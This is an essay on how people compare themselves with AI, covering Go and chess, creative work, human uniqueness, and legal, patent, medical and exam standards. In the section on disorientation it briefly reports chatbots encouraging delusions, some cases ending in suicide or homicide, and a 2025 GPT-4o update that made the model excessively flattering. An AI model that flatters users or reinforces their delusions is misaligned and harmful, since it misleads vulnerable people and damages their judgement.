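Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo four games to one in 2016 and retired in 2019. He told South Korea's Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player through enormous effort, there would still be an entity that nobody could defeat. He told The New York Times in 2024 that losing to AI had felt like his whole world was collapsing, and that he could no longer enjoy the game.

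Festinger's theory doesn't fit Lee well. In 2016 AlphaGo was close enough to his level for him to win a game, but by 2019 the best programs were far beyond any person, and he still measured himself against them. His rank may explain this. A player ranked 500th in the world is already used to having 499 people above her, so one more program makes little difference. Lee had been at or near the top of the rankings for years, and a player who wants to be the best can't reach that goal when programs are stronger than any person.

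Other professional Go players kept playing and learned from the programs. In a 2023 paper in the journal PNAS, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They found that players' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared, and that players tried new moves more often. Because a program rated the moves, part of the improvement may be that people now play more like programs. Better play also doesn't prove that the players felt better about themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann's designers, for example, improved after watching an AI but were less proud of the results.

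### Chess since 1997

Chess players have had longer to get used to machines. Anicker (2025) writes in *When machines take over* that none of today's elite players could hope to win a single game against the best engine. Yet people still play in enormous numbers. Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had reached 100 million members, though that figure counts accounts rather than active players, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* had brought in many of them. The figure is good evidence that chess stayed popular despite engines, but not that engines made it more popular.

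One reason may be that the machines took over gradually. When Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, he accused IBM of giving the computer human help. Anicker thinks the accusation was plausible because engines of the time calculated far better than people but planned badly, so a grandmaster's intuition could still have improved their play. Kasparov later promoted a form of chess in which people teamed up with computers. By 2017, a human partner could only make an engine play worse.

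For much of those twenty years, players could tell themselves that machines only calculated and didn't understand chess as people did. In Tesser's terms, they could treat calculation as less relevant to being a good player. That became harder when commentators found AlphaZero's style deep as well as accurate.

Professional chess players had stopped treating engines as opponents, but they still compared their moves with the engines' choices. Anicker studied 271 hours of commentary on world championships and their qualifying tournaments from 2013 to 2024. Commentators most often mentioned an engine's assessment with some version of "the engine says", which appeared 158 times. Anicker argues that engines have become the sole authority on what counts as a good move. Grandmasters still win tournaments by beating each other, but an amateur watching at home can see on the screen when both players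 missed the best move.

Chess players mostly rank themselves against other people, as Festinger would have expected, but they use a vastly superior machine to judge individual moves. Chess therefore supports his account of rivalry more than his account of the standards people use.

### Writers and designers

Most people's work is harder to score than a chess game. Avital Balwit, an Anthropic executive, used to write memos and strategy documents at 2,000 words an hour. In an account that Tyler Cowen published on Marginal Revolution in May 2025, she said she still wrote better than the AI models of the time, but they were much faster, and she expected their quality to pass hers too. Every time she used Claude for a task at work, she felt impressed and humbled.

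Balwit's account fits the prediction that being outperformed hurts most when the rival is a near-equal in a field central to one's identity, since the model was faster than she was but not yet better. The problem also affects how she sees other people. She writes that her partner's brilliance is a large part of why they are together, but that when she has a hard question, she now sometimes asks the model instead of him.

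Some people respond by caring less about the skill, which is one of the responses in Tesser's model. In *Mentally preparing for the age of superintelligence*, a software developer writes that being "smart" has been a big part of his identity for as long as he can remember, and that he can't see where superintelligence would leave him. It comforts him that his children don't care how smart he is, but he admits that he still secretly hopes superintelligence isn't close.

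Surveys suggest that the same person can feel both threatened and motivated by AI. *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2026) surveyed 507 journalism and communication students in China. Those who compared their abilities with AI more often were more anxious about losing future jobs to it, but also more eager to learn to use it. Psychologists call the first response contrast, in which people dwell on the gap, and the second assimilation, in which they treat the better performance as something they can learn from. The survey can't show that comparing caused either response.

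AI can also unsettle people's view of their own work without outperforming them. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 651 people in Britain and the United States to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. In each of three studies, people reported feeling less authentic while making the AI-assisted work. On a 7-point scale, the average ratings were 4.95 for the AI-assisted work and 6.14 for the solo work in the first study, 4.97 and 6.21 in the second, and 5.30 and 6.15 in the third. The effect sizes (the average gap between a person's two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those gaps) were 0.69, 0.88 and 0.53.

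In the first two studies, participants also said that the AI-assisted work reflected who they were less well (effect sizes of about 0.7) and that the work itself had motivated them less. They reported more guilt and shame, but levels of both were low. In the second study, average guilt rose from 1.41 to 1.84 on a 7-point scale. Negative emotions as a whole did not rise significantly in the first study. When Carson and colleagues accounted for how much effort people had put in, the difference in motivation disappeared, but the difference in how well the work reflected them remained.

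The participants chose which works to recall, so the works made alone and those made with AI may differ in ways other than the use of AI. In the second study, for example, 59 of the works made alone were crafts or hobby projects, compared with 25 of the AI-assisted ones. Carson and colleagues think that AI-assisted work feels less authentic because its makers see less of their own love in it. They tried to test this by prompting people to dwell on the parts of their work that they had or hadn't felt passionate about, but the prompts changed neither how much love people saw in the work nor how authentic they had felt.

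The participants rated the works they made with AI as less creative and lower in quality than the ones they made alone, so their difficulty wasn't that a machine had outperformed them. People usually learn how good they are partly from what they make, and this is harder when the work doesn't feel like their own. A designer who doesn't feel that a poster is hers learns little about her own ability when a client praises it.

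### Comparing only with other people

People can still judge themselves against one another when machines outperform them, as most chess players do. This works in chess because the rules forbid players to consult an engine during a game, so a better result normally means a better player.

In most offices, nobody enforces a rule against using AI. If one copywriter writes better without help but a colleague has access to a stronger model, or is better at instructing it, the colleague may produce better copy in half the time. Their manager can still rank them by results, but neither copywriter can tell how much of the ranking reflects writing ability, skill with AI, or the AI subscription each of them has.

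Conlon and Schwardmann's market suggests how small the differences between people can be when everyone has the same AI. The professionals wrote longer instructions to the coding agent than the amateurs did (89 words per game against 60), but buyers rated the professionals' games only 0.13 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a professional's game would beat an amateur's about 54% of the time. The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how much of the professionals' usual advantage the agent had removed. Still, a game developer who learned that she was barely ahead of people with no special experience would find little comfort in comparing herself with humans.

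Zhang and Lee (2026), in *The Comparative Trap*, argue that AI users have begun to treat what they can do with AI as part of their own ability, and to compare it with what their peers can do with AI. In their survey of 396 Chinese users, nearly all under 36, people more inclined to compare themselves with others were also more afraid of falling behind (a correlation of about 0.5) and reported more compulsive use of AI. Zhang and Lee think comparison drives the fear and the fear drives the use, but a single survey can't rule out that heavy use makes people more anxious about their peers.

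A very capable AI may reduce the credit people get from colleagues as well as the credit they give themselves. In *The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026), 50 people watched videos of a team meeting that included an AI, and judged the work either from their own point of view or from a co-worker's. They generally saw more ownership and meaning in the job when the AI was less competent or took less initiative. The sample was small and the meetings were staged, so this evidence is tentative.

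### From chess and Go to paid work

Chess and Go show that people can stay devoted to a skill, and keep improving at it, long after machines have surpassed them, but they are weaker evidence about jobs. Spectators watch a world championship because people are playing in it, so a better engine doesn't replace the players, whereas a company that needs a contract translated mostly wants a good translation. Similarly, cars didn't end running as a sport, but hardly anyone now earns a living by carrying messages on foot.

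The best reason to hope the lesson of chess applies to work is that customers may also prefer things made by people. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by telling some buyers which games a person had designed. Buyers who didn't know would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and buyers who did know would pay 6.0 cents more. The gap between those two amounts is well within chance. In one study, they also told some buyers that their money would go to the human designer, which also made no detectable difference. Without the labels, buyers couldn't tell the two kinds of game apart.

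These games lasted one minute, cost less than a dollar, and were made by designers the buyers would never meet. Carson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred handmade objects, sometimes even to machine-made ones that worked better. The preference was strongest for objects that express something about their owner. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to the creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about music and books, where a few stars dominate the market.

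## Human uniqueness and disorientation about AI

A translator who no longer takes pride in her work can still believe that humans have something no machine has. That belief is about the species, so it doesn't depend on how good she is at her job. People have had to revise such beliefs before, and writers on AI often cite Sigmund Freud's account of how badly they reacted.

### Freud's three blows and Safranski's fourth

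In *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis* (1920, the English version of a 1917 essay), Freud argued that science had wounded humanity's self-love three times. Copernicus showed that the Earth was not at the centre of the universe, a position people had taken as a sign of their importance. Darwin showed that humans, who had claimed divine descent and denied that animals could reason, were related to the other animals. The third blow, which Freud thought was the most painful, was his own claim that much of mental life is unconscious and the ego therefore "is not master in its own house".

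Freud told this story to explain why people disliked psychoanalysis. He said the obstacle was emotional, not intellectual, which let him treat disagreement as a symptom. But people could also have rejected his theories because the evidence was poor. Similarly, those who attribute doubts about AI to wounded pride may be overlooking good reasons for those doubts.

In *Die vierte Kränkung* (2026), roughly "the fourth affront", the German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski counts AI as another blow. According to a Bloomberg column in Mint, he argues that intelligence can no longer be what makes people special, because machines will outdo them in many intellectual fields and perhaps in all. He is fairly cheerful about this. He thinks people were wrong to settle on intelligence as their special quality after the earlier blows, and that the quality was really spirit (*Geist*). According to Watson's *Wie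 wir die KI vermenschlichen und dabei uns selbst entwerten*, he thinks AI lacks feelings, a body, an unconscious and a will, among other things.

In an interview for Krone's *Safranski erklärt, warum KI den Menschen kränkt*, Safranski calls the machine-like part of human thinking "dead spirit". It includes chess and mathematics, which he is happy to leave to AI. He says the hurt comes from noticing how mechanical parts of our mental life are, including the stock phrases we repeat. This is closer to Freud's third blow than to the first two, since it concerns how minds work rather than where humans rank.

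The column objects that Safranski assumes AI can never become conscious. Another weakness of his answer as a reference point is that there is no test for *Geist*, whereas anyone can check whether a program plays better chess than a person. No achievement by a machine could therefore count against the claim that only people have *Geist*. The claim can reliably comfort people, but it can't help them find out how they compare with machines.

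### Redefining intelligence after each success

Computer scientists have complained for decades that people stop regarding a task as intelligent once a machine can do it. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", is usually credited with the remark that as soon as something works, nobody calls it AI any more. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that people downgrade such tasks to mere mechanical abilities to preserve humanity's distinction.

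Chess lost its standing in this way after Deep Blue. In a more recent example from the article, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, and the news got little attention. A friend of the article's author thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or even superhuman.

Schmitter (2026), in *Das Anekdotische entlastet doch enorm*, describes the kind of relief that Hofstadter's explanation implies. At a lecture on AI in Berlin that October, the speaker showed a picture, made by an AI in 2024, of a South Asian woman dressed as the pope, and most of the audience laughed. Schmitter compared her own relief to that of a child who finds a harmless uncle inside a frightening bear costume, but then wondered whether AI would go on making such silly mistakes.

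### Santoro and Monin's experiments

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people discussing AlphaGo's victories also kept turning to what AI couldn't yet do. In five studies with 5,111 participants, they tested whether people who felt less unique would change their idea of what it means to be human.

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) examines 20 human attributes. Simmons expected people to see ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, as shared with AI, and the other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and having relationships, as distinctively human. A survey of 200 people confirmed this division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but the gap was small for the shared ones and large for the distinctive ones.

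The researchers then had about 800 people read an article, half about the AI revolution and half about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. In further experiments, Santoro and Monin examined whether any humanlike description of a non-human thing would have the same effect, and whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effect kept appearing, even when participants read no article and the researchers only mentioned that AI was improving.

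Simmons doesn't report how much the ratings rose, so the change may have been slight. People also gave the ratings right after reading or hearing about AI, so they are poor evidence of a lasting change of mind. Santoro and Monin add, in their own summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, that they collected the data before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened by news of AI progress.

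To the researchers' surprise, participants who had read about AI did not rate abilities that machines had, such as logic and language, as any less essential to being human. Hofstadter's account suggests that participants should have, at least if people treat "intelligent" and "essentially human" as much the same thing. Participants did place more value on what machines seemed to lack.

### Self-protection or correction

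Santoro and Monin suspected that people were protecting their sense of being special, but there is a less emotional explanation, which is that reading about AI may just draw attention to whatever separates people from machines. Similarly, someone asked what is essential to being a bird might mention wings, but after reading an article about bats, she would be more likely to mention feathers, since bats also have wings.

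People also had a good reason to stop treating chess as proof of intelligence, since Deep Blue had beaten the world champion without being able to do anything else.

If people are correcting a mistake, their judgement should depend on what the machine did and how, but if they are protecting themselves, learning that a machine did it may be enough to change their judgement. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports research in which people judged creative writing more harshly if they believed AI had written it. Being told who wrote it gave them no new information about the words on the page. But readers may value the effort or experience behind a poem as a matter of taste, rather than to defend humanity. The bias also isn't universal. Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers didn't pay detectably more for computer games when they knew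 a person had designed them.

Committing to a standard in advance would help separate the two explanations. Suppose a critic says today that she will call a machine intelligent once it wins a major literary prize under a false name. If a machine does so and she keeps her word, her standard was sincere. If she instead decides that novels are only patterns of words, she seems more likely to be protecting her conclusion that machines aren't intelligent. She should also apply her standards to people, so if she dismisses a chess program because it merely calculates, she shouldn't admire a grandmaster for calculating well.

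Santoro and Monin's experiment could be extended to test directly for a self-protective motive. Before reading about AI, some participants could write about something they value in themselves, an exercise psychologists use to make people less defensive. If the article then raised their ratings less than it raised other participants' ratings, self-protection would probably be part of the explanation. If participants were only noticing a contrast, as with birds and bats, the exercise should make little difference.

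Related research gives the self-protection theory little support. The Sentience Institute describes four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy made the AI seem more threatening than sentience did. Santoro and Monin's participants had regarded happiness, love and desire as distinctively human, so if people mainly feared losing their uniqueness, a machine with feelings should have worried them more than one that acts on its own. However, the experiments measured threat in general, and people have other reasons to fear an autonomous machine.

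### Philosophical vertigo

People might also respond to AI by losing confidence in the ideas they use to judge it, without defending or replacing those ideas. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) call this vertigo in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*. Pollak and Morrin study psychosis at King's College London, and Shanahan is a computer scientist at Imperial College London who also works for Google's parent company. They mean that people become less sure how to decide what is real, what has a mind and whom to believe, which differs from changing their minds about a particular fact.

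They divide it into three parts:

- *Ontological shock* is a rapid rethinking of what kinds of things exist. Someone who has always divided the world into people and objects might experience it during a conversation with a chatbot that seems to be neither.
- *Epistemic destabilisation* is a loss of agreement about what counts as evidence and who counts as a reliable witness.
- *Affective saturation* is a feeling that everything is urgent and full of meaning because some enormous, ill-defined change is about to happen.

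Pollak and colleagues accept that none of these is new, but argue that the way they now occur together and reinforce one another is. Their paper is a conceptual proposal and doesn't measure vertigo in anyone. The proposal would also be hard to test as it stands, because they write that confidently expressed opinions about AI may be a symptom too, so both baffled and certain people could count as cases.

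They suggest two routes to vertigo. The public route is everything people hear about AI from news, advertising, entertainment and friends. The private route is conversation with AI, which they think can change how people form beliefs. They treat a chatbot's statement as testimony, which people weigh by how much they trust the source. They suggest that people may give the statement more weight if the chatbot has a warm manner or remembers past conversations.

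A calculation with invented numbers shows how the routes could combine. Suppose that a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that chatbots are conscious, which is odds of 1 to 9. Her chatbot tells her that it is. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × *r*,

where *r* is how many times likelier she thinks the chatbot is to make this claim if it is true than if it is false. If *r* is 3, her odds become 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. If its friendly manner leads her to trust it more, so that *r* is 9, she ends up at 50%, though its claim is no better as evidence. If news coverage had already raised her starting point to 25%, the same trusted claim would take her to 75%.

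Here the conversation has changed one belief, but Pollak and colleagues worry more about what they call epistemic drift, in which she keeps giving the chatbot extra weight on any subject.

Safranski's remedy is to remember that AI only plays back patterns found in human behaviour. Pollak and colleagues doubt that knowing this protects people, who respond socially to computers even when they know they are dealing with one. They prefer the "Garland test", named after the writer of the film *Ex Machina*, to the Turing test. A system passes the Garland test if people believe it is conscious while knowing that it is artificial. Pollak and colleagues say current systems already pass for many users.

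### Someone who never uses AI

Pollak and colleagues claim that the public route can affect people who hardly use the technology. Even a retired bus driver who has never used a chatbot might see advertisements for AI companions, hear warnings that criminals can imitate voices, and watch on television as software does a week's work in seconds. If his grandson then rang to ask for money, he might hang up and ring back on his grandson's usual number, whereas a few years ago he would have trusted the voice.

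AI has changed what this man accepts as evidence, which is a mild form of epistemic destabilisation. But he isn't disoriented, because when one way of recognising his grandson became unreliable, he found another in under a minute. It would be vertigo if he could no longer think of anything that would settle the question, or if he also began to doubt the evening news and his doctor's advice. Ontological shock seems less likely still. When he reads that the biologist Richard Dawkins believes an AI is conscious, he can decide that Dawkins is being silly and think no more about it.

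Most of what reaches him is about machines that resemble people, and only the television demonstration is about machines that outdo them. Pollak and colleagues think that AI unsettles people because it is half familiar. If so, systems far beyond human ability might be less disorienting than today's, provided that they also seemed less human.

In experiments, *AI-induced dehumanization* finds that when AI shows social and emotional abilities, people attribute a humanlike mind to it and then judge real people to be less human. According to LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, participants who had seen robots do things like dancing were more willing to support housing workers in capsule dormitories. When the robots had extreme abilities that no human has, the effect reversed and people saw other people as more human, which *AI-induced dehumanization* calls a contrast effect.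 An AI that is both superhuman and charming could push people's judgements of each other in opposite directions.

### How many people feel disoriented

The surveys that Pollak and colleagues cite are about beliefs and habits. Around 10% of adults think AI is already conscious, and about another 10% think it may become conscious. A person can hold either view calmly, so these figures don't show how many people are disoriented. A better survey would track the same people every year and record how sure they are about what has a mind, which sources they trust, and whether any change in these has distressed them.

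It could also test their hypothesis about age. They suggest that older people grew up with a sharper distinction between people and machines, so fewer of them will come to believe that an AI has feelings, but those who do will find the change more upsetting. Younger people may attribute feelings to AI more readily and be less troubled by it. Some existing surveys fit the prediction about belief. They find younger people more willing to attribute sentience to AI, and some older groups more uncertain or fearful about it. Testing the prediction about distress requires data on individuals who changed their minds, because a group can be wary of AI even if none of its members has been upset by a change of belief.

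Pollak and colleagues also draw on psychiatric cases in which chatbots encouraged or even suggested delusions, sometimes in people with no recorded history of severe mental illness. A few of these cases ended in suicide or homicide. Pollak and colleagues call them "sentinel events" and regard them as the visible extreme of something much more widespread. The cases matter in themselves, but they can't show how common milder disorientation is. Similarly, doctors who treat several people for severe reactions to peanuts can't tell from those patients how many others feel slightly unwell after eating them, or whether anyone else does. They would have to ask people who never came to the hospital.

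The most suggestive evidence from Pollak and colleagues has the same problem. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and some members of online groups devoted to AI and spiritual awakening say that their outlook changed around then. Pollak and colleagues call this an unintentional natural experiment, but say that attempts to measure any rise are not yet available. People who join such groups are unusual to begin with. OpenAI also gave ChatGPT a memory across conversations that month, so even a clear rise wouldn't show that flattery caused it.

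### Whether people will absorb a fourth blow

Sceptics can reply that people got over the earlier blows. Hardly anyone now feels humiliated by living on a planet that goes round the sun. The blows may not even have lowered people's standing. According to Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud*, Freud took the comparison between Copernicus and Darwin from the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, who gave a eulogy after Darwin's death in 1882. Du Bois-Reymond said that Darwin had put man in "his proper place at the head of his brethren", which made humans relatives of the other animals but still ranked them first.

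Weber (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Kränkung*, places AI in a long series of technologies that have shaken people's image of themselves. He expects AI to change that image slowly, and notes that it has already had more than 60 years to do so. The comparison with Copernicus holds in one important respect, because people can give up a belief about their place in the universe and still go to work, raise children and enjoy chess.

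The way people responded to earlier blows to their sense of uniqueness is less reassuring. Some never accepted them, and the *Scientific American* columnist thinks many still believe the universe was created for their benefit. According to Safranski, others consoled themselves with their intelligence. If he is right, AI threatens the belief that helped them recover.

AI also differs from the earlier discoveries in ways that could make it harder to accept. Copernicus and Darwin described facts about nature, whereas people built AI. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* draws on the philosopher Günther Anders's idea of "Promethean shame", the shame that people feel before the perfection of their own machines. People also had to adjust to Copernicus's discovery only once, because the Earth's orbit has stayed much the same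 since, but AI keeps changing. Someone who adjusted quickly to the last model and decided that humour makes humans special may have to think again if the next model is funny.

Challenges to human uniqueness don't affect everyone equally. Freud remarked that young children see no great difference between themselves and animals and aren't surprised when animals talk in fairy tales, so Darwin's discovery could hardly have upset them. If Pollak and colleagues are right about age, people who grow up with talking machines may have just as little sense of human uniqueness to lose.

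## Legal, professional and educational standards based on human performance

Institutions find it harder than individuals to change their human reference points because these are built into their rules. Courts compare a driver who has hit someone with an ordinary careful driver, and universities grade students against one another. Once machines outperform the people in these comparisons, an institution can keep the human standard, adopt one based on machine performance, or judge people together with the machines they use.

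### The reasonable person

In most accident cases, courts decide whether someone was negligent by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation, so people who did their best can still be found negligent. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, a man's haystack caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers said he had below-average intelligence and asked for a lower standard. The judges refused, partly because courts cannot easily measure each person's abilities. In 1881 the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a man born "hasty and awkward" is as much trouble to his neighbours as a careless one.

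In *The Reasonable Computer*, the law professor Ryan Abbott (2018) argues that everyone will soon be hasty and awkward compared with machines. He writes that under American law, the supplier of a machine that injures someone is probably liable even if nobody was careless (strict liability), while a person who causes the same injury is liable only if she was negligent. Abbott proposes that courts apply the negligence standard to a self-driving car once its supplier has shown that it is safer than a reasonable person. Courts would then judge human drivers by what a computer would have done.

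He imagines a child running into the road 150 feet ahead of a car that is travelling at 40 miles an hour. A self-driving car would stop in about 100 feet. For any driver,

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + braking distance.

At that speed a car covers about 59 feet a second. If it needs 77 feet to brake, a woman who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 88 feet before she brakes and stops after 165 feet, too late to avoid hitting the child. She is not liable under current law if a reasonable driver would have reacted no faster. Under Abbott's standard she would be liable, even though she would have had to react in 0.4 seconds to match the computer.

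The standard would apply only where it was practicable for a driver to let a computer drive. It would not apply if no such computer existed, if she couldn't get one, if it cost too much, or if there was an overriding reason not to use it, such as a regulation requiring a human driver. Manheim's claim that self-driving cars already have fewer accidents than people therefore wouldn't be enough to change the standard for everyone.

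Abbott expects drivers to complain that this is unfair. He replies that courts already treat below-average drivers this way. In 1919, for example, a Minnesota court held a 77-year-old man with poor sight and hearing liable for running over a seven-year-old boy. Abbott also thinks it would be more unfair to leave victims uncompensated for injuries that a computer would have prevented, since it makes no difference to them who was driving.

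The argument about victims is in tension with the other half of his proposal. Someone hit by a self-driving car can probably claim under strict liability now, but under Abbott's rule she would get nothing unless the car had done worse than a reasonable driver. His case therefore depends on preventing accidents, by making safer machines cheaper to supply and human driving more expensive to insure. *Just Strict Liability* takes nearly the opposite view, that handing such decisions to machines fails other people even when it is reasonable, and that those responsible should pay for any harm.

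Abbott's standard would also change what counts as careless. The man with the haystack could have copied his neighbours, but a driver can't match a computer's reflexes however careful she is, so she could avoid liability only by not driving.

Courts could instead ask whether a reasonable person would have let the computer drive, since a driver can at least make that choice. Abbott considers and rejects this test. Suppose a self-driving car is ten times safer than a person overall but half as safe on ice, and a careful driver who chose to drive herself skids on black ice. A court that asked which was safer in general would blame her for driving, even though she was the better driver in those conditions. If the court asked which was safer on ice, she would have had to know about the ice and the computer's weakness before she set off. Courts could reduce these difficulties by considering only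 what she could have known.

Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, doubts the need to overturn conventional liability. He calls experts' demands to do so "ahistorical" and thinks courts can protect accident victims by making fault easier to establish under the existing rules.

### The skilled person in patent law

A patent lets an inventor stop other people from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years. This limits competition and can hold back other researchers, so governments refuse patents for obvious inventions. The test is whether an invention would have been obvious to a "person having ordinary skill in the art", an imaginary worker who knows the relevant publications but isn't an innovator. The idea goes back to a nineteenth-century case in which the US Supreme Court decided that making doorknobs from clay or porcelain, instead of metal or wood, was a job for a skilled mechanic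 and not an invention. In 2007 the court said the skilled person has "ordinary creativity" and is not "an automaton".

Abbott, in *Everything Is Obvious*, argues that patent law's "skilled person" should become a machine once machines do most of the inventing in a field. American courts already consider how educated the workers in a field are, and he would have them also consider which technologies those workers use. Applicants would have to disclose when a machine had done the work of an inventor, so that the patent office knew in which fields machines did most of the inventing. Examiners could then judge whether an invention was obvious by finding out how easily a standard machine reproduced it.

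People could still obtain patents if they had an unusual insight, a better machine than everyone else or, most likely in Abbott's view, private data. But as standard machines improved, every invention might eventually become obvious. He sees this as a reason to stop granting patents, since inventors would no longer need the incentive. Abbott's *The Reasonable Robot* extends this thinking to a general principle that the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour.

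Burk (2021), in *AI Patents and the Self-Assembling Machine*, replies that patent law has never required inventing to be difficult. He compares AI to hybridomas, cells that researchers make by fusing an antibody-producing cell with a cancer cell. Researchers might make hundreds of fusions to get one useful antibody. They could expect to find one without knowing which it would be, and they could still patent it. Similarly, trying an AI system on a problem may be obvious even if the particular solution is not.

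Burk is right that an easy invention isn't necessarily an obvious one, but his argument is weaker against Abbott's reproduction test. If ordinary AI systems produced the same molecule almost every time, a skilled person who used them could have predicted that molecule.

Running such a test would be difficult. The European patent attorneys Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, point out that a language model can give different answers to the same question, so patent offices would have to decide how many attempts to allow. Suppose a model proposes the claimed invention in 5% of attempts. The chance that it does so at least once in *n* attempts is

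1 − 0.95^*n*,

which is 64% for 20 attempts and over 99% for 100. A rival who wanted to defeat a patent could simply keep asking. The office would also have to keep old models, since a newer one might have learned about the invention in training. Even an old model would have an unfair advantage, because examiners would give it a question that they had worked out only after seeing the invention.

*We Robot Comments on Ryan Abbott's Everything is Obvious* (2018) observes that the hard part of inventing is often finding the problem, and that somebody must still decide which problem to give the machine. It adds that few cases seem to depend on exactly how skilled the skilled person is. Many promising drugs are already obvious candidates, but companies won't pay for clinical trials unless patents let them recover the cost. A stricter test of obviousness could therefore stop useful drugs from reaching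 patients, unless governments paid for trials in some other way.

Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, expects patents to survive by rewarding sudden insights. He thinks AI will make obvious whatever people could find by patient experiment, as Thomas Edison did, but not ideas like Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor. American courts once required a "flash of genius", a test Congress abandoned in 1952 after critics found it vague and subjective. Perritt doesn't propose reviving it, because he argues that insights would pass the present test for obviousness, since nobody could have predicted them from earlier work. But this assumes that AI cannot have such insights, which became harder to believe after OpenAI's model produced mathematical results contrary to experts' expectations.

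Patent offices have so far kept the human standard. In April 2025 a European Patent Office appeal board ruled that ChatGPT's answers do not represent a skilled person's understanding, partly because they depend on unknown training data and the exact wording of the question (IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person*). American officials have said that even the AI tools they are developing for examiners are based on a conventional skilled person (Messinger's *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool*). The American office also treats AI as a tool that cannot be an inventor (USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*).

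Clarke-Williams (2026), in *European Patent Office judge says AI could force change in obviousness threshold*, reports a judge's view that the office may need a new obviousness threshold as AI spreads. Inventors who avoid AI would have to meet it too. Carpmaels & Ransford's *AI and inventive step* notes that the European test takes no account of how someone made an invention.

### A doctor and a diagnostic system

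Doctors must meet the standard of care, which is roughly the care a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would give. Courts usually rely heavily on what doctors normally do. But in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington State court found eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient for glaucoma, although their profession didn't routinely test people her age.

Suppose a doctor reads scans of 100 patients with tumours and misses 8 of the tumours, while an available AI system misses 4. If a court judges carelessness by customary practice, the doctor isn't careless as long as competent colleagues also work without the system. Once most of them use it, the court may find her careless even though she has got no worse at reading scans.

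A court could instead weigh costs against benefits, following a formula from the American case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). It is careless to leave out a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the chance that it prevents a harm and *L* the size of that harm. If one patient in 100 has a tumour, relying on the system finds four more tumours in every 10,000 scans, so *P* is 0.0004. If a missed tumour does $500,000 worth of harm, *P* × *L* is $200. A doctor who refuses to spend $20 a scan on the system is then careless. But if it also sends an extra one in 20 healthy patients for a $5,000 biopsy, false alarms add nearly $250 a scan to *B*, and she is right not to rely on it. The numbers of missed tumours alone don't settle the question.

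Now suppose that she uses the system but can overrule it, and that both would miss the same two tumours. The system catches six that she would miss, and she catches two that it would miss. She misses eight tumours if she always trusts her own judgement and four if she always follows the system. If she could tell which was right whenever they disagreed, she would miss only two.

When a doctor overrules an AI system, a court should ask what she knew at the time. She may have seen an earlier scan that the system was not given, or known that it does badly on patients with metal implants. Her decision can then be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. Overruling the system out of habit is careless whatever the outcome, although a patient who came to no harm would have no claim.

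Abbott's standard would make it safest for her to agree with the system every time. She would be liable whenever she wrongly dismissed a tumour that the system had found, because the system would have done better, but if she accepted its mistake, she could say that it had done no better. If she always agreed, the two patients whose tumours only she would have found would go undiagnosed. A court that judged her as a doctor working with the system could instead ask whether she had a good reason for disagreeing, or sought a second opinion.

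### Exams, credentials and pay

Employers use a degree or professional qualification to judge roughly what its holder can do, and a grade to judge how she compares with others. Both used to be fairly reliable even when students worked at home. Now that AI can write a good essay, a take-home essay is poor evidence that the student could have written it.

Examiners could let everyone use AI, which is closer to how people work, but the marks might then be a poor measure of the students' own ability. Two law students might score 50 and 80 without AI, and 88 and 91 with it. If chance typically shifts each mark by about five points (one standard deviation), an exam without AI would almost certainly rank them correctly, while an exam with AI would do so only about two times in three. An employer with the same AI may not mind which student it hires, but the better student would lose most of the reward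 for her skill.

Some institutions allow AI in some assessments but not in others. From 2025 the University of Sydney let students use it by default except in supervised exams and tests. The accountancy body ACCA announced in December 2025 that it would stop most candidates from taking exams at home from March 2026, because cheating methods were developing faster than its safeguards. Employers have both restricted and allowed AI in job interviews. In June 2025 Google's chief executive said that the company would hold at least one round of interviews in person, to check that candidates knew the fundamentals. Soon afterwards Meta was preparing coding interviews in which candidates could use an AI assistant.

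Unaided exams remain useful where people need the skill to check a machine's work. An accountant who can't read a balance sheet won't notice that an AI has counted a loan as income. Testing how fast she adds a column of figures is harder to justify, unless the examiners want to measure diligence or general ability.

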